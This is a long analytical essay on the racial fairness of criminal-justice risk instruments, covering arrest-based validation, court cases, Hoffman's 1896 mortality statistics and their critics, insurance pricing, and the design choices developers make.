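Validating a tool against more arrest records can reveal many faults, such as careless coding or an outdated formula, but it cannot show whether those records misrepresent crime. To test that, researchers need evidence from outside the justice system, such as interviews with victims. Many agencies do not have even the first kind of validation to show the public. Kent and colleagues found that developers of tools used in policing rarely release their validation reports, if they have written any.

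### An estimate from Harris County

Zilka and colleagues used surveys to estimate how much differential enforcement affects real instruments. They reconstructed people's arrest histories in Harris County, Texas, from court records for 1992 to 2012. They then calculated the scores that 10,000 randomly chosen people would have received on four instruments with public formulas. Two were scales from the Public Safety Assessment, one for any new arrest and one for a new violent arrest. The others were Virginia's pretrial instrument and the British Offender Group Reconviction Scale. None of the four uses race.

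The first comparison was between Black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar arrests. Black people scored slightly higher on all four instruments. An agency that made only this comparison would probably have judged the instruments close to neutral.

The researchers then estimated how many crimes had not led to arrest. They divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate, the share of crimes that lead to arrest, to get the total number of crimes. At a rate of 3%, for example, 60 arrests would imply 2,000 crimes, 1,940 of them without an arrest. They took the rates for drug offences and drunk driving from the survey of people's own behaviour, and the rates for theft and violence from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which interviews a sample of American households. They assigned the crimes without arrests at random among people of the same race, sex and age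 group, giving more to those who already had arrests for that kind of crime. Then they matched people again, using both arrests and simulated crimes.

| Instrument | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
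| Virginia pretrial instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are percentages of each instrument's full range. On the scale for any new arrest, which runs from one to six, a gap of 7.1 percent is about a third of a point.

The method almost guarantees the direction of this result, because if white people's crimes lead to arrest less often, a white person with the same number of crimes will tend to have fewer arrests and therefore a lower score. The study's contribution is its estimate of the size of the gap, which depends on strong assumptions. The researchers applied national arrest rates to a single county, and they had no data on how unseen crimes are spread among people with records. The Black–white gap stayed fairly stable when they varied their assumptions widely, though it roughly doubled when they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five. The results for Hispanic people were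 much less reliable, because the victim survey included too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for them.

Zilka and colleagues suspect that drug and drunk-driving arrests explain why the gap was wider on the scale for any new arrest than on the scale for violent arrest. Defenders of the instruments would expect that difference, since many of them accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of drug crime.

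### The case for violent arrests

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, give the defenders' fullest reply. They call arrest for a violent offence "the most unbiased criterion available". Police have a lot of discretion over whom to stop and search for drugs, but less over how to respond to a robbery when the victim wants them to act. They add that victims' descriptions of their attackers show nearly the same racial proportions as arrest records, and that offenders' own reports of serious violence show similar racial differences.

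The researchers tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. One of the researchers, Lowenkamp, worked for the federal courts office that developed it. The PCRA has fifteen items, and criminal history accounts for nine of its 18 possible points. The researchers followed more than 33,000 Black and white people, matched on age, sex and type of offence, for at least a year.

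The PCRA predicted violent arrest well for both groups, with an AUC of 0.72 for Black people and 0.75 for white people. A given score corresponded to nearly the same rate of violent arrest in each group. In the moderate-risk category, 16% of Black people and 14% of white people were arrested for a violent offense. If anything, the PCRA slightly overstated the risk for white people. Black people scored about one point higher on average, and criminal history accounted for 66% of that difference.

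Skeem and Lowenkamp ask whether this could be "bias predicting bias", with skewed records predicting later skewed decisions by the police. They answer no, for three reasons. Criminal history predicts violent arrest about equally well in both groups. Other facts, such as unemployment and drug problems, improve the prediction even after accounting for criminal history. Similar instruments also predict offending that people report about themselves or that others report about them.

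The last reason is the strongest because its evidence comes from outside police files. That evidence shows that the scores measure something about conduct as well as policing. It does not show that a Black person and a white person with the same score have behaved alike, because an instrument can rank people correctly within each group and still overstate the risk of one group as a whole. The point about unemployment and drug problems has some merit, but both may also affect how often a person encounters the police.

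Equal prediction is weaker evidence because, in the two-group example, an instrument that used group membership predicted arrests perfectly in both groups, yet its scores were still wrong about conduct. The slight overstatement of white people's risk is also inconclusive. It could result from heavier policing of Black people or from a real difference in violent offending, whatever the causes of that difference, including past injustice.

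The same uncertainty affects Skeem and Lowenkamp's answer to Harcourt, who has argued that criminal history now stands in for race. They reply that criminal history predicts violent arrest much better than race does, and that it accounts for most of the link between race and violent arrest. Both findings would hold if Black people committed more violent crime, but they could also hold if police gave Black people longer records for the same conduct. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often violent crimes lead to arrest.

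### Testing the reply

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses police reports from sixteen American states between 2007 and 2016. It covers about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in which the police had recorded both people as Black or white. Police made arrests in 56% of the incidents with white offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders. The gap was widest for aggravated assault, at 62% and 44%, and robbery, at 36% and 19%. For rape, the rates were nearly equal, at 27% and 25%.

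In Tennessee, recorded simple assaults by Black offenders were less likely to lead to arrest than those by white offenders, the opposite of what many critics would expect. Much of the difference is due to geography. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. Nashville police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, Black and white offenders faced similar arrest rates. But Memphis accounted for half of the state's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, which lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders.

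These two cities closely resemble the invented example, with arrest about twice as likely in one as in the other. An instrument fitted to rearrests across Tennessee would probably understate the risk of violence from people in Memphis. That might benefit a defendant there, but not the residents of the places where he is likely to offend, who are also mostly Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. Differences in how departments record crimes could also explain part of the gap.

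Police reports leave out crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato and colleagues tried to account for these crimes in a 2023 study. They used the victim survey to estimate how the chance of a report varied with the offence, the injury, the place and the people involved, then applied those estimates to police records from 2006 to 2015. This let them estimate arrest rates for all offences, including unreported ones.

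| Offence | Reported, Black offenders | Reported, white offenders | Arrest, Black offenders | Arrest, white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 55% | 51% | 9% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% | 60% | 25% | 34% |
| Simple assault | 47% | 45% | 18% | 22% |

Overall, 21% of violent offences by white people and 17% of those by Black people led to an arrest, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the true rates could be equal. Once the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the racial difference almost disappeared for every offence except robbery, for which white offenders were still more likely to be arrested. The figures for sex offences are especially uncertain because victims report so few of these crimes.

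The defenders' reply is well supported on the narrow question of race and violence. These studies show no evidence that police generally arrest Black people more often than white people for the same violent crime. The 2023 study also cites research that followed serious young offenders into adulthood and found no racial difference in their chances of arrest.

Arrest rates still vary widely around the average. In the 2021 study, police in Vermont made an arrest in 82% of recorded simple assaults, compared with less than 35% in Arkansas. The effect of race also changed with the cases the researchers included. In 2021 they found that white offenders were more likely to be arrested mainly when the victim was white, but in 2023 they found that, for assaults, the difference appeared mainly when the victim was Black. In both studies they warned that their statistical models did not fully fit the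 data, so neither study gives a reliable figure for the effect of race itself.

Violent arrest is therefore a better proxy than arrest in general, but the chance that a violent offence leads to arrest varies with the type of offence as well as the place. An instrument that predicts any violent arrest could rate a likely sex offender as safer than someone likely to commit an aggravated assault, because so few sex offences end in arrest. The defence also applies only to instruments that predict violent arrest rather than any arrest, and even these may use old drug arrests as predictors.

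### Ewert v. Canada

An instrument can also be inaccurate for a group that had hardly any members in the sample used to develop it. Jeffrey Ewert made this complaint in *Ewert v. Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018. Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder and had spent more than thirty years in federal prisons. The Correctional Service of Canada used five psychological and actuarial tools to assess prisoners for psychopathy and for the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

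He first complained in April 2000. The Service admitted there were open questions about the tools and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it told him a review was under way, but the trial judge found no evidence that it had finished one. Meanwhile, officials considered scores from some of the tools when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

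The government defended the tools partly by arguing that actuarial tests provide objective information and so counteract bias in subjective clinical assessments. The judges thought this argument helped Ewert. If the tools were useful because scientists could validate their results, that was "all the more reason" to require the Service to check them. The government also argued that an actuarial score cannot be accurate or inaccurate and can only predict strongly or weakly. The judges replied that the Service should then make sure it relied on scores that predicted strongly.

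The court held, by seven votes to two, that the Service had broken a law requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Service had known of credible doubts about the scores for years and had not investigated them, though it could have. That was enough for a breach, and Ewert did not have to prove that the scores were wrong. To keep using the tools, the Service would at least have to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges thought the law required the Service to keep accurate records of test scores, not to study the tests.

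All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. His expert witness testified that the tools were probably affected by cultural bias, but could not say whether the effect was small and tolerable or severe. The court therefore had no basis for finding that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk, and the majority noted that the tools might understate it. The ruling did not overturn any decision about Ewert or forbid the use of the tools.

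In their commentary *Ewert v. Canada*, Hill and Wolfe, who represented Aboriginal Legal Services in the case, observe that outsiders rarely see this kind of prison decision except through such lawsuits. Ewert first complained eighteen years before the court declared that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law.

A later study by Lee, Hanson and Blais, *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, examined two tools for predicting sexual reoffending, Static-99R and Static-2002R. Static-99R is a revised version of one of the tools Ewert had challenged. The study compared results for 653 people of Indigenous heritage and 1,560 white people, all with a history of sexual crimes. In its summary of the study, Public Safety Canada concluded that there was now enough evidence to justify using Static-99R with Indigenous people, but not Static-2002R. This split result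 supports the court's view that such tools need checking, because evidence for one tool may not apply to another, even one with a similar name and purpose.

Studies of sexual reoffending generally count new charges or convictions, and most sexual offences never lead to either. If Canadian police pursued Indigenous suspects more readily than white ones, a tool could predict new charges accurately for both groups and still overstate how often Indigenous people reoffend. Researchers can use these studies to test whether a tool predicts official records equally well for each group, but they would have to ask victims or former prisoners to find out whether those records reflect conduct equally well.

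## Accurate predictions drawn from an unjust past

Even when the records are correct, a risk score may not be objective. Suppose a city underfunds one district's schools for forty years while local employers refuse to hire its residents. More of the residents then commit burglary, and police record every burglary. An instrument fitted to those records would give the district's residents higher scores, and the scores would accurately reflect how often people from the district commit burglary.

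Someone who calls such a score objective may mean only that it describes the record correctly. As Jorgensen puts it, a score offers no "deep insight" into a person's nature. But listeners often also take it to mean that the score explains the person and justifies treating the person worse. Neither claim follows from the description. The same burglary rate could result from bad character or from a lack of jobs, and even if officials knew the right explanation, they would still have to decide who should bear the risk.

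### Hoffman's death rates

A study of life insurance shows how easily an author can slide from description to explanation. Frederick Hoffman, the statistician of the Prudential Insurance Company, told readers of *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896) that he was German and so "fortunately free from a personal bias". He said he had used only statistics and had printed his tables so that readers could reach their own conclusions.

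His main table covers deaths in ten southern cities from 1890 to 1894. White residents died at a yearly rate of 20.1 per 1,000 (108,045 deaths over 5,371,355 person-years), and Black residents at 32.6 per 1,000 (68,012 deaths over 2,085,679 person-years). The difference was greatest among children. According to life tables from the 1880 census, about 74 percent of white babies born in Washington would reach the age of five, compared with about 50 percent of Black babies.

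These rates are procedurally objective, but Hoffman claimed the causes lay "in the race traits and tendencies" of Black people and not in the conditions of their lives. He tested this by comparing death rates on high and low ground in Washington and Baltimore, since people thought low, damp ground was unhealthy. In Washington, the Black death rate exceeded the white rate by 76% on the lowest ground and 81% on the highest. In Baltimore, the figures were 89% and 64%. Hoffman concluded that the excess was about the same everywhere, although in Baltimore it was more than a quarter smaller on the highest ground than on the lowest. He also looked at crowding in the districts, but did not compare Black and white families with similar incomes, houses, jobs or medical care.

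Hoffman's own book contains evidence for social causes. He quoted Savannah's health officer, who reported that half of the Black children who died there had never seen a doctor. Hoffman blamed the parents' ignorance, and thought more Black patients in Richmond saw doctors because they were better educated. In Mobile, the group with the higher death rate changed within a few decades, so a higher rate can't be proof of inborn weakness. The white death rate there fell from 48.3 per 1,000 in 1843–55 to 24.1 in 1876–94, while the Black rate rose from 30.3 to 35.6.

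Hoffman avoided this difficulty by treating the effects of how people lived as further racial traits. More than a quarter of Black babies in Washington were born outside marriage, so he called immorality "a race trait" and traced syphilis, tuberculosis and infant deaths to it. This method could turn almost any hardship into evidence of inferiority. A reviewer for the American Academy of Actuaries calls this a fundamental error of analysis and says he "didn't examine his priors", meaning the beliefs he started with.

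### Miller and Du Bois reply

Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, answered Hoffman in detail in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897). He accepted that Hoffman had no personal hostility to Black people, but argued that an author without conscious bias can still be partial to his own opinions. He suspected that Hoffman had collected facts to support a conclusion he had already reached.

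Miller's most important question was whether Black Americans died at a higher rate than white people who lived in the same conditions. Hoffman had not tried to show that they did. Miller had no perfectly matched groups either, so he used the nearest available comparisons. The death rate in Munich was 33.4 per 1,000, slightly above the 32.6 for Black residents of Washington, and Miller asked what "direful agent of death" was at work in the cities of Hoffman's native Germany. White residents of New Orleans had died at a rate of 59.6 in the 1850s, far above the rate for Black residents in the 1890s.

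Miller also pointed to change over time. The Black death rate in the District of Columbia fell from 40.8 per 1,000 in 1876 to 29.5 in 1896, too fast for a change in heredity. Tuberculosis had been rare among enslaved people, according to a southern doctor whom Miller quotes, and became common after emancipation. Miller mocked the idea of a racial trait that had "graciously suspended its operation for two hundred years". His best comparison came from the army, where Black and white soldiers were of similar ages and had the same food, work and medical treatment. In 1895, Black soldiers had the lower death rate. One year's figures for healthy young men can't prove much about cities, but the two groups were more alike than any compared in Hoffman's main table.

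The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois also reviewed Hoffman's book in 1897, and two years later he published *The Philadelphia Negro*, a study of the city's Black residents. *Poverty, Racism, and the Public Health Crisis in America* (2021) credits him with showing that money, sanitation and education explained the city's racial differences in mortality. Du Bois found a very high Black death rate in the ward with the worst slums and a low one in a ward with good houses and clean streets. This comparison can't rule out the effects of other differences between the wards, but it tests the explanation that Hoffman dismissed.

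An accurate forecast requires the right explanation for the death rate as well as a correct rate. Hoffman predicted, in another work that Miller quotes, that the Black population would probably stop growing after thirty years and then slowly disappear. Instead, it grew from about 7.5 million in the 1890 census to nearly 12 million in the 1930 census. An inherited weakness would have persisted, but deaths from bad water and a lack of doctors fall when a city provides clean water and doctors.

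### What insurers did with the figures

Hoffman's employer, Prudential, had been using race to set prices for years before he published his book. Heen (2009), in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates*, reports that in 1881 the company cut the benefits it offered Black adults by a third for the same premium. Massachusetts banned the practice in 1884, and several other northern states followed. The laws could not make companies look for Black customers, so most told their agents not to solicit them in those states. Hoffman's book supplied a scientific justification for what insurers were already doing. He continued to defend unequal prices. *Race and Mortality* (1902), a note in a medical journal, quotes him as calling equal rates for the races "the height of folly".

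Metropolitan Life, a rival company, charged Black and white customers the same premiums from 1894 but required Black applicants to have a full medical examination. In 1907, after new mortality tables again showed a large racial gap, it introduced separate plans for "substandard" risks. The company's historian, whom Heen quotes, explained that keeping equal premiums "would have been discrimination against the whites". The insurers' best argument is that if members of one group make more claims and pay the same premiums, other customers, who may also be poor, have to cover the difference.

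But insurers did not apply the argument consistently. Metropolitan's figures for 1911–16 show that, between the ages of 35 and 44, Black men died at a rate 20% above that of white men, while white men died at a rate more than 72% above that of white women. The racial gap was much wider between 15 and 24, when Black men died at over twice the rate of white men. Yet companies selling these small policies divided customers by race and not by sex. By their own reasoning, charging white men and white women the same premiums was unfair to the women. Mortality rates alone could not settle which gap ought to affect the price.

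Insurers changed their prices before the racial gap in mortality closed. An industry report in 1939 found that Black mortality averaged 83% above white mortality among holders of these policies. Metropolitan equalized benefits in 1948, and the industry adopted a single mortality table for all races in the early 1960s. Heen attributes the change to the rejection of racial biology after the Second World War and to pressure from civil rights groups. Falling death rates for everyone also helped, because companies could equalize prices while cutting them. Some of the old policies lasted much longer. In 2000 the insurer American General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders, some of whom were still paying up to a third more than white customers.

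### Hellman on compounding injustice

Suppose that Hoffman had explained the figures correctly and blamed slums and poor medical care. Prudential could still have charged Black customers more, since a company that sells life insurance loses money on an early death whatever caused it. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has an objection to this kind of pricing that does not depend on any mistake about the facts. Her argument, in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), runs roughly as follows:

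1. An injustice has harmed some people and left them with a feature, such as poor health or a greater chance of arrest.
2. A decision-maker who had no part in that injustice uses the feature as a reason to treat them worse.
3. The decision-maker thereby compounds the injustice, by making its effects worse or spreading them to another part of the victims' lives.
4. Everyone has a moral reason not to compound an injustice.
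5. So the decision-maker has a moral reason not to treat the victims worse on this basis, even if the feature is real and the prediction is accurate.

A case that Hellman discussed in 1997 makes the fourth premise attractive. Some American insurers refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, or charged them more, because they expected these women to make more claims. The insurers had not committed the abuse, and their predictions may well have been right. Many people still think it is wrong to charge a woman a higher premium because her partner beat her.

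Hellman deliberately claims only that there is *a* reason against the decision, which other reasons can outweigh, so a judge could accept her argument and still detain a dangerous man who grew up in terrible poverty. Her claim still changes what an agency has to show to justify detention, though a critic could call it too weak to guide anyone. The agency has to show both that its prediction is accurate and that detention does enough good to outweigh the wrong of compounding an injustice.

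The first premise is harder to apply to individuals. A formula that scores people on unemployment gives the same points to a man whom employers rejected because of his race and a man who lost his job for stealing. Hellman's reason applies to the first man but perhaps not to the second. The third premise is also open to dispute. An insurer may say that charging the usual price for a risk only leaves an injustice uncorrected, and that correcting it is the government's job. That reply is weaker for courts and prisons because they are part of the government, which in many places helped cause the original injustice.

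Jorgensen reaches a similar limit on grounds of fairness, arguing that wrongdoing by some people can't justify imposing extra burdens on others who resemble them. She would let officials use a predictor if people know about it and can deliberately avoid it, and if any unavoidable burdens are distributed fairly or outweighed by benefits to the people who bear them. By that test, a court could probably count a defendant's own missed hearings but not his parents' arrests. Her rule is easier to apply than Hellman's because it doesn't require tracing the history behind each feature. She accepts that it would rule out most current uses of these tools in bail decisions.

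### Mayson on prediction, and two replies

Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that a better formula may not remove a problem that lies in the past itself. Every prediction uses past events to estimate future ones. If an unequal society has made an event more common in one racial group, any method that predicts it accurately will tend to give members of that group higher scores. For instance, if 40% of one group and 20% of another are arrested within two years, well-calibrated scores must average 40% in the first group and 20% in the second.

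Mayson therefore doubts three popular remedies: removing inputs that correlate with race, adjusting a formula so that the groups' scores match, and abandoning formulas. The first two can make predictions less accurate without changing the conditions behind the difference. The third returns the decision to a judge, who also predicts from experience of the same unequal world but doesn't write down how. Under her argument, some instruments can still be better than others, since an agency can choose to predict serious violence and ignore minor arrests. She recommends that agencies define more precisely which risks matter, and says a risk they can't measure without racial distortion should not justify coercion.

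One reply to both Hellman and Mayson is that ignoring a real risk harms other people. If a court releases a man who is likely to commit a robbery, his victim will often live near him and have suffered from the same poverty and neglect. In *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997), the legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued that Black Americans have suffered more from the state's failure to protect them from crime than from harsh enforcement. On this view, a court that disregards accurate scores to avoid compounding past injustice against a defendant may compound it against his victim.

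This is a serious objection, and Hellman's argument allows for it because her reason can be outweighed. But the objection supports detention only if detention prevents more harm than it causes. If a court detains ten people who each have a 30% risk of a new violent arrest, it prevents about three such arrests while they are held, but it also detains about seven people who would not have been arrested for violence. Residents of a poor district may want protection from the three, but the other seven are also their neighbours and relatives. The harm of detention also includes its effects on people after their release.

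Mayson replies that courts can use a score to direct help instead of detention. A court could respond to a high risk of missing a hearing with a text message and a lift, and to a high risk of rearrest with drug treatment or a job. Hellman's objection would then mostly no longer apply, since the victims of injustice would get something they need. Savannah's health officer recommended both kinds of response to the same child deaths. In his 1894 report, he called for strict laws against neglectful parents and proposed that the city appoint a Black physician. The city made the appointment, and the next year's report described it as satisfactory.

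Using risk scores to decide who gets help is also difficult, because the scores predict arrest, and the people most likely to be arrested may not be those who would benefit most from treatment. Two people with a 60% risk of arrest may respond quite differently to the same drug programme. Court-ordered help can also come with drug tests and appointments, and a person who misses one may be jailed. The reply is convincing where the help is voluntary or the penalties for failing are light, but much less so where "support" means closer supervision.

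### Predictions that produce their own evidence

Officials who act on a prediction change the records that come afterwards. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt describes one way this happens in *Against Prediction* (2007), and calls it the ratchet effect.

Suppose a town has 2,000 people in a smaller group and 8,000 in a larger one. At any time, 10% of the smaller group and 5% of the larger group are carrying something illegal. Police search 1,000 people a year and catch everyone they search who is carrying. In the first year they search at random. After that, they divide their searches between the groups according to the previous year's catches.

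| Year | Searches, smaller group | Searches, larger group | Caught, smaller group | Caught, larger group | Smaller group's share of people caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 333 | 667 | 33 | 33 | 50% |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| 4 | 667 | 333 | 67 | 17 | 80% |

The first year's figures are accurate, because a third of the people carrying something illegal belong to the smaller group. By the fourth year, that group makes up 80% of the people caught, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The police also have an incentive to continue, since the total number of people they catch rises from 60 to about 83.

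An analyst could notice the mistake by dividing catches by searches, which would still give 10% and 5%. That correction isn't possible with criminal records, because they list a person's arrests but not the searches that found nothing. In the fourth year, members of the smaller group are twice as likely to be carrying and sixteen times as likely to get a record. An instrument that counts earlier arrests would then add this difference to their scores. Harcourt adds that profiling can increase crime overall if the less closely watched group offends more and the watched group changes little.

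Detention can also affect a person's later record by changing what happens to them. Laufer (2019), in *Compounding Injustice*, looked for this effect in Philadelphia. He collected the first 12,066 case summaries filed in 2011 in the Court of Common Pleas, which tries the city's more serious cases and whose judges had not been using risk algorithms to set sentences. He then calculated the Public Safety Assessment scores each defendant would have had, to compare people with similar scores who had received different sentences.

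Laufer used a linear regression to adjust for those scores and for criminal history, age, sex, race, guilty pleas and the seriousness of the crime. The outcome was the number of days of new minimum sentences a person received up to two years after the minimum term ended. Among 6,215 defendants, each extra day of the original maximum sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of later sentences, or about 47 days for each extra year. To compare people convicted of the same crime, he repeated the analysis for 1,473 defendants whose only conviction was for one drug-dealing offence. The figure was 0.094, or about 34 days for each extra year.

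These results don't show that the longer sentences caused the later ones. Judges may have known things that the summaries leave out, such as a juvenile record, and given longer sentences to people who were already more likely to return. Laufer acknowledges this problem. His model also explains less than 1% of the variation in later sentences in the full sample, so it is of very little use for predicting what will happen to any one defendant. The estimated effect shrank when he followed people for longer. Black defendants appeared to accumulate more prison time later than white defendants did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

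Studies that use the random assignment of cases to judges give better evidence of causation, because a defendant's risk does not determine whether he gets a strict judge. Laufer cites one from Michigan, by Harding and colleagues, in which a prison sentence raised the chance of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 percentage points compared with probation. Most of that increase came from people breaking the rules of supervision, not from new felonies. He also cites two studies that found more rearrests among people whom courts had detained before trial. Other research he reviews found little or no effect of prison on later crime, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. It is clearer that the burden falls more on Black defendants. In Philadelphia filings from early 2019, courts detained 31.8% of Black defendants before trial and 22.3% of others.

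Where detention does raise the chance of rearrest, a high score that leads to detention makes the prediction more likely to come true. But if a high score leads to good supervision and the person stays out of trouble, the prediction will look wrong, as may have happened with Burgess's tables.

Laufer also built a mathematical model of someone who faces many assessments over a lifetime. Let *p* be the chance that an assessment labels the person high risk, and let *X* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. For the second and later assessments, the chance is a weighted average of the previous chance and the previous label:

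*pᵢ* = [*i*/(*i* + 1)] × *pᵢ₋₁* + [1/(*i* + 1)] × *Xᵢ₋₁*

If someone starts with a chance of one half, one high-risk label raises it to two thirds, and a second raises it to three quarters. If the first label is low risk, the chance falls to one third. Early labels have the most influence because each new label counts for less.

With that starting point, the model is the same as Pólya's urn, in which a player draws a ball from an urn containing one red and one white ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value between zero and one, with every value equally likely. Two people who began alike could therefore end up with a 10% and a 90% chance of a high-risk label through early luck alone. Laufer assumed this kind of reinforcement, and his Philadelphia data do not show how strong it is in real courts. But in the model,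 validation would not detect it. At every stage, two thirds of the people with a two-thirds chance of a high-risk label get one next, so a researcher checking the scores would find them perfectly calibrated and see no sign that everyone had started out the same.

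## The choices developers make and what each one values

A well-calibrated score may not show how developers built the instrument, so anyone who wants to know what the instrument favours has to examine their choices. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) examines these choices for instruments used in American sentencing, drawing largely on developers' own manuals and reports. Developers decide whose records to use, what counts as failure, how long to track people, which facts to score, how much weight to give them and which scores count as high risk. Eaglin argues that many of these decisions settle disputed questions of sentencing policy, and that developers usually make them without guidance from the law.

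*On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) makes a similar argument from the philosophy of science, that designing a machine-learning system requires trade-offs that reflect values, and that some of these trade-offs affect groups unequally. This argument is useful for reading Eaglin's list, because almost every option on it helps some people and harms others.

### Whose records, and what counts as failure

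Eaglin's descriptions of four instruments show how much developers' starting choices vary. ORAS is the Ohio Risk Assessment System, and VRAG is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which Canadian researchers developed.

| Instrument | People in the data | What counts as failure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORAS, community supervision tool | 681 adults charged with an offence and referred to probation services | Arrest for a new crime | 1 year |
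| COMPAS | About 30,000 presentence reports and probation intake cases | Any arrest, including for a misdemeanour | About 2 years |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | 41,563 people from four counties | Rearrest or, for people sentenced to prison, a return there for a technical violation | 3 years |
| VRAG | People in two Canadian studies | A new charge for a violent offence, or a similar act inside an institution | 5 years |

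Pennsylvania's commission left out 63 of the state's 67 counties, so a defendant from one of them gets a score that reflects how people behaved, and how police responded, in the other four. If arrests are rarer in his county than in those four, the score will tend to overstate his chance of arrest, and if they are more common it will tend to understate it. Ohio's researchers drew on fourteen counties to get more variety, but their sample was small. The mix of people in a sample also matters. Kent and colleagues report that Northpointe developed COMPAS mainly on men, who reoffend more often than women, and that a later study found the tool systematically overestimated women's risk.

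Most developers count arrests as failures, so a person can fail even if prosecutors drop the case or a court acquits. Counting arrests is hardest on people whom the police watch closely. Counting only convictions would protect people arrested by mistake, but it would miss offenders whom prosecutors could not convict, and researchers would have to wait longer for the results. An agency that wants to forecast how many people will return to its prisons has good reason to count technical violations, such as missing an appointment with a probation officer, failing a drug test or failing to pay a court debt. But counting them makes a defendant who is likely only to fall behind on payments look more like one who is likely to commit a robbery.

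Some developers explain their choice of outcome. The ORAS team settled on arrest largely because events later in the criminal process would have needed a longer study, though it also collected data on convictions, probation violations and breaches of institutional rules. VRAG's developers thought charges involved less measurement error than convictions. They also used their own judgment, counting assaults without physical contact and acts inside institutions that research assistants thought would have led to charges outside. Eaglin found no explanation from Northpointe or the Pennsylvania commission.

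Developers can define recidivism more strictly than by rearrest, but it takes work. Prisons in Catalonia have used an instrument called RisCanvi since 2009, and its developers count a failure only when someone enters prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain that this is hard to establish because courts are slow, so a person may return to prison for a crime that came before the first sentence. Officials had been applying the legal rules by hand and rarely updated the data. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a computer program, checked its results against the officials' labels, and used it to classify 17,542 releases, about seventeen times as many as RisCanvi's developers had used. That arrest data is easier to get is therefore a weaker excuse for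 using it than it was, at least where courts and prisons keep good records.

The length of the follow-up period can change a risk estimate as much as the definition of failure. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli et al., 2020) cites a study of VRAG in which 15% of people had committed a new violent offence after three and a half years, 31% after six and 43% after ten. If an agency called anyone above 30% high risk, the average person in that study would fall below the threshold at three and a half years and above it at six. A short follow-up is cheaper and keeps the data recent, but it misses people who reoffend later. Including them means relying on older records, from a time when laws and policing may have been different.

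### Predictors and weights

In 1996 three criminologists reviewed the research on reoffending and identified seventeen predictors with strong statistical support. Eaglin lists criminal history, criminal companions, substance abuse, family structure, socioeconomic status, gender and race among them. Developers usually leave out race for constitutional and ethical reasons, even where it would improve the prediction, but often include gender. Both choices are value judgments. Including gender lowers women's scores and raises men's, and leaving it out makes women look more dangerous than they are. Counting unemployment penalizes poor defendants, but ignoring it can hurt a defendant whose steady job would have shown he was a low risk.

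Developers could instead choose factors only by how well they predict reoffending. Greene and colleagues quote two statisticians, Richard Berk and Justin Bleich, who wrote that even shoe size could go into a formula if it predicted reoffending, and that the reason it did so "is immaterial". This position is at least consistent, but a developer who accepts it for shoe size and rejects it for race has conceded that predictive power is not enough to justify including a factor.

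State law may also forbid a sentencing judge to consider a fact that affects the score. According to Eaglin, Minnesota bars judges from considering offences that did not lead to conviction, and Indiana bars them from considering acquittals. Yet agencies in Minnesota and courts in Indiana could use the Level of Service Inventory, which includes earlier arrests. An Indiana judge who had to disregard an acquittal could therefore receive a score raised by the arrest that preceded it. Eaglin found no reference to such rules in the published accounts of how developers built their instruments.

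Developers also inherit each other's choices. Pennsylvania's commission looked for factors common in existing instruments and used those already in its data. Even correcting the data takes judgment. Eaglin imagines a report of a twenty-seven-year-old man who has just finished a hundred-year sentence for robbery. One researcher might change the sentence to ten years, another to one year, and a third might discard the case.

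The next choice is how to weight the factors. Many developers still follow Burgess and give every factor the same weight. Others follow Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, who in 1930 gave more weight to factors that predicted better. Eaglin reports that developers now consider the two methods about equally accurate, but Kent and colleagues cite research in which equal weights did notably worse on average. Which method is more accurate may depend on the data. Equal weights also have the advantage that a probation officer or defendant can add up the points and find a mistake.

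Even a developer who weights every factor equally can count a single theft twice by scoring arrests and convictions separately. Pennsylvania's commission scored them separately, and almost 40% of the score on a draft of its eight-factor tool depended on past arrests. California's instrument has eighteen criminal history factors, some of which overlap. Such a design favours people who have clean records but unstable lives over people with old convictions who have since settled down.

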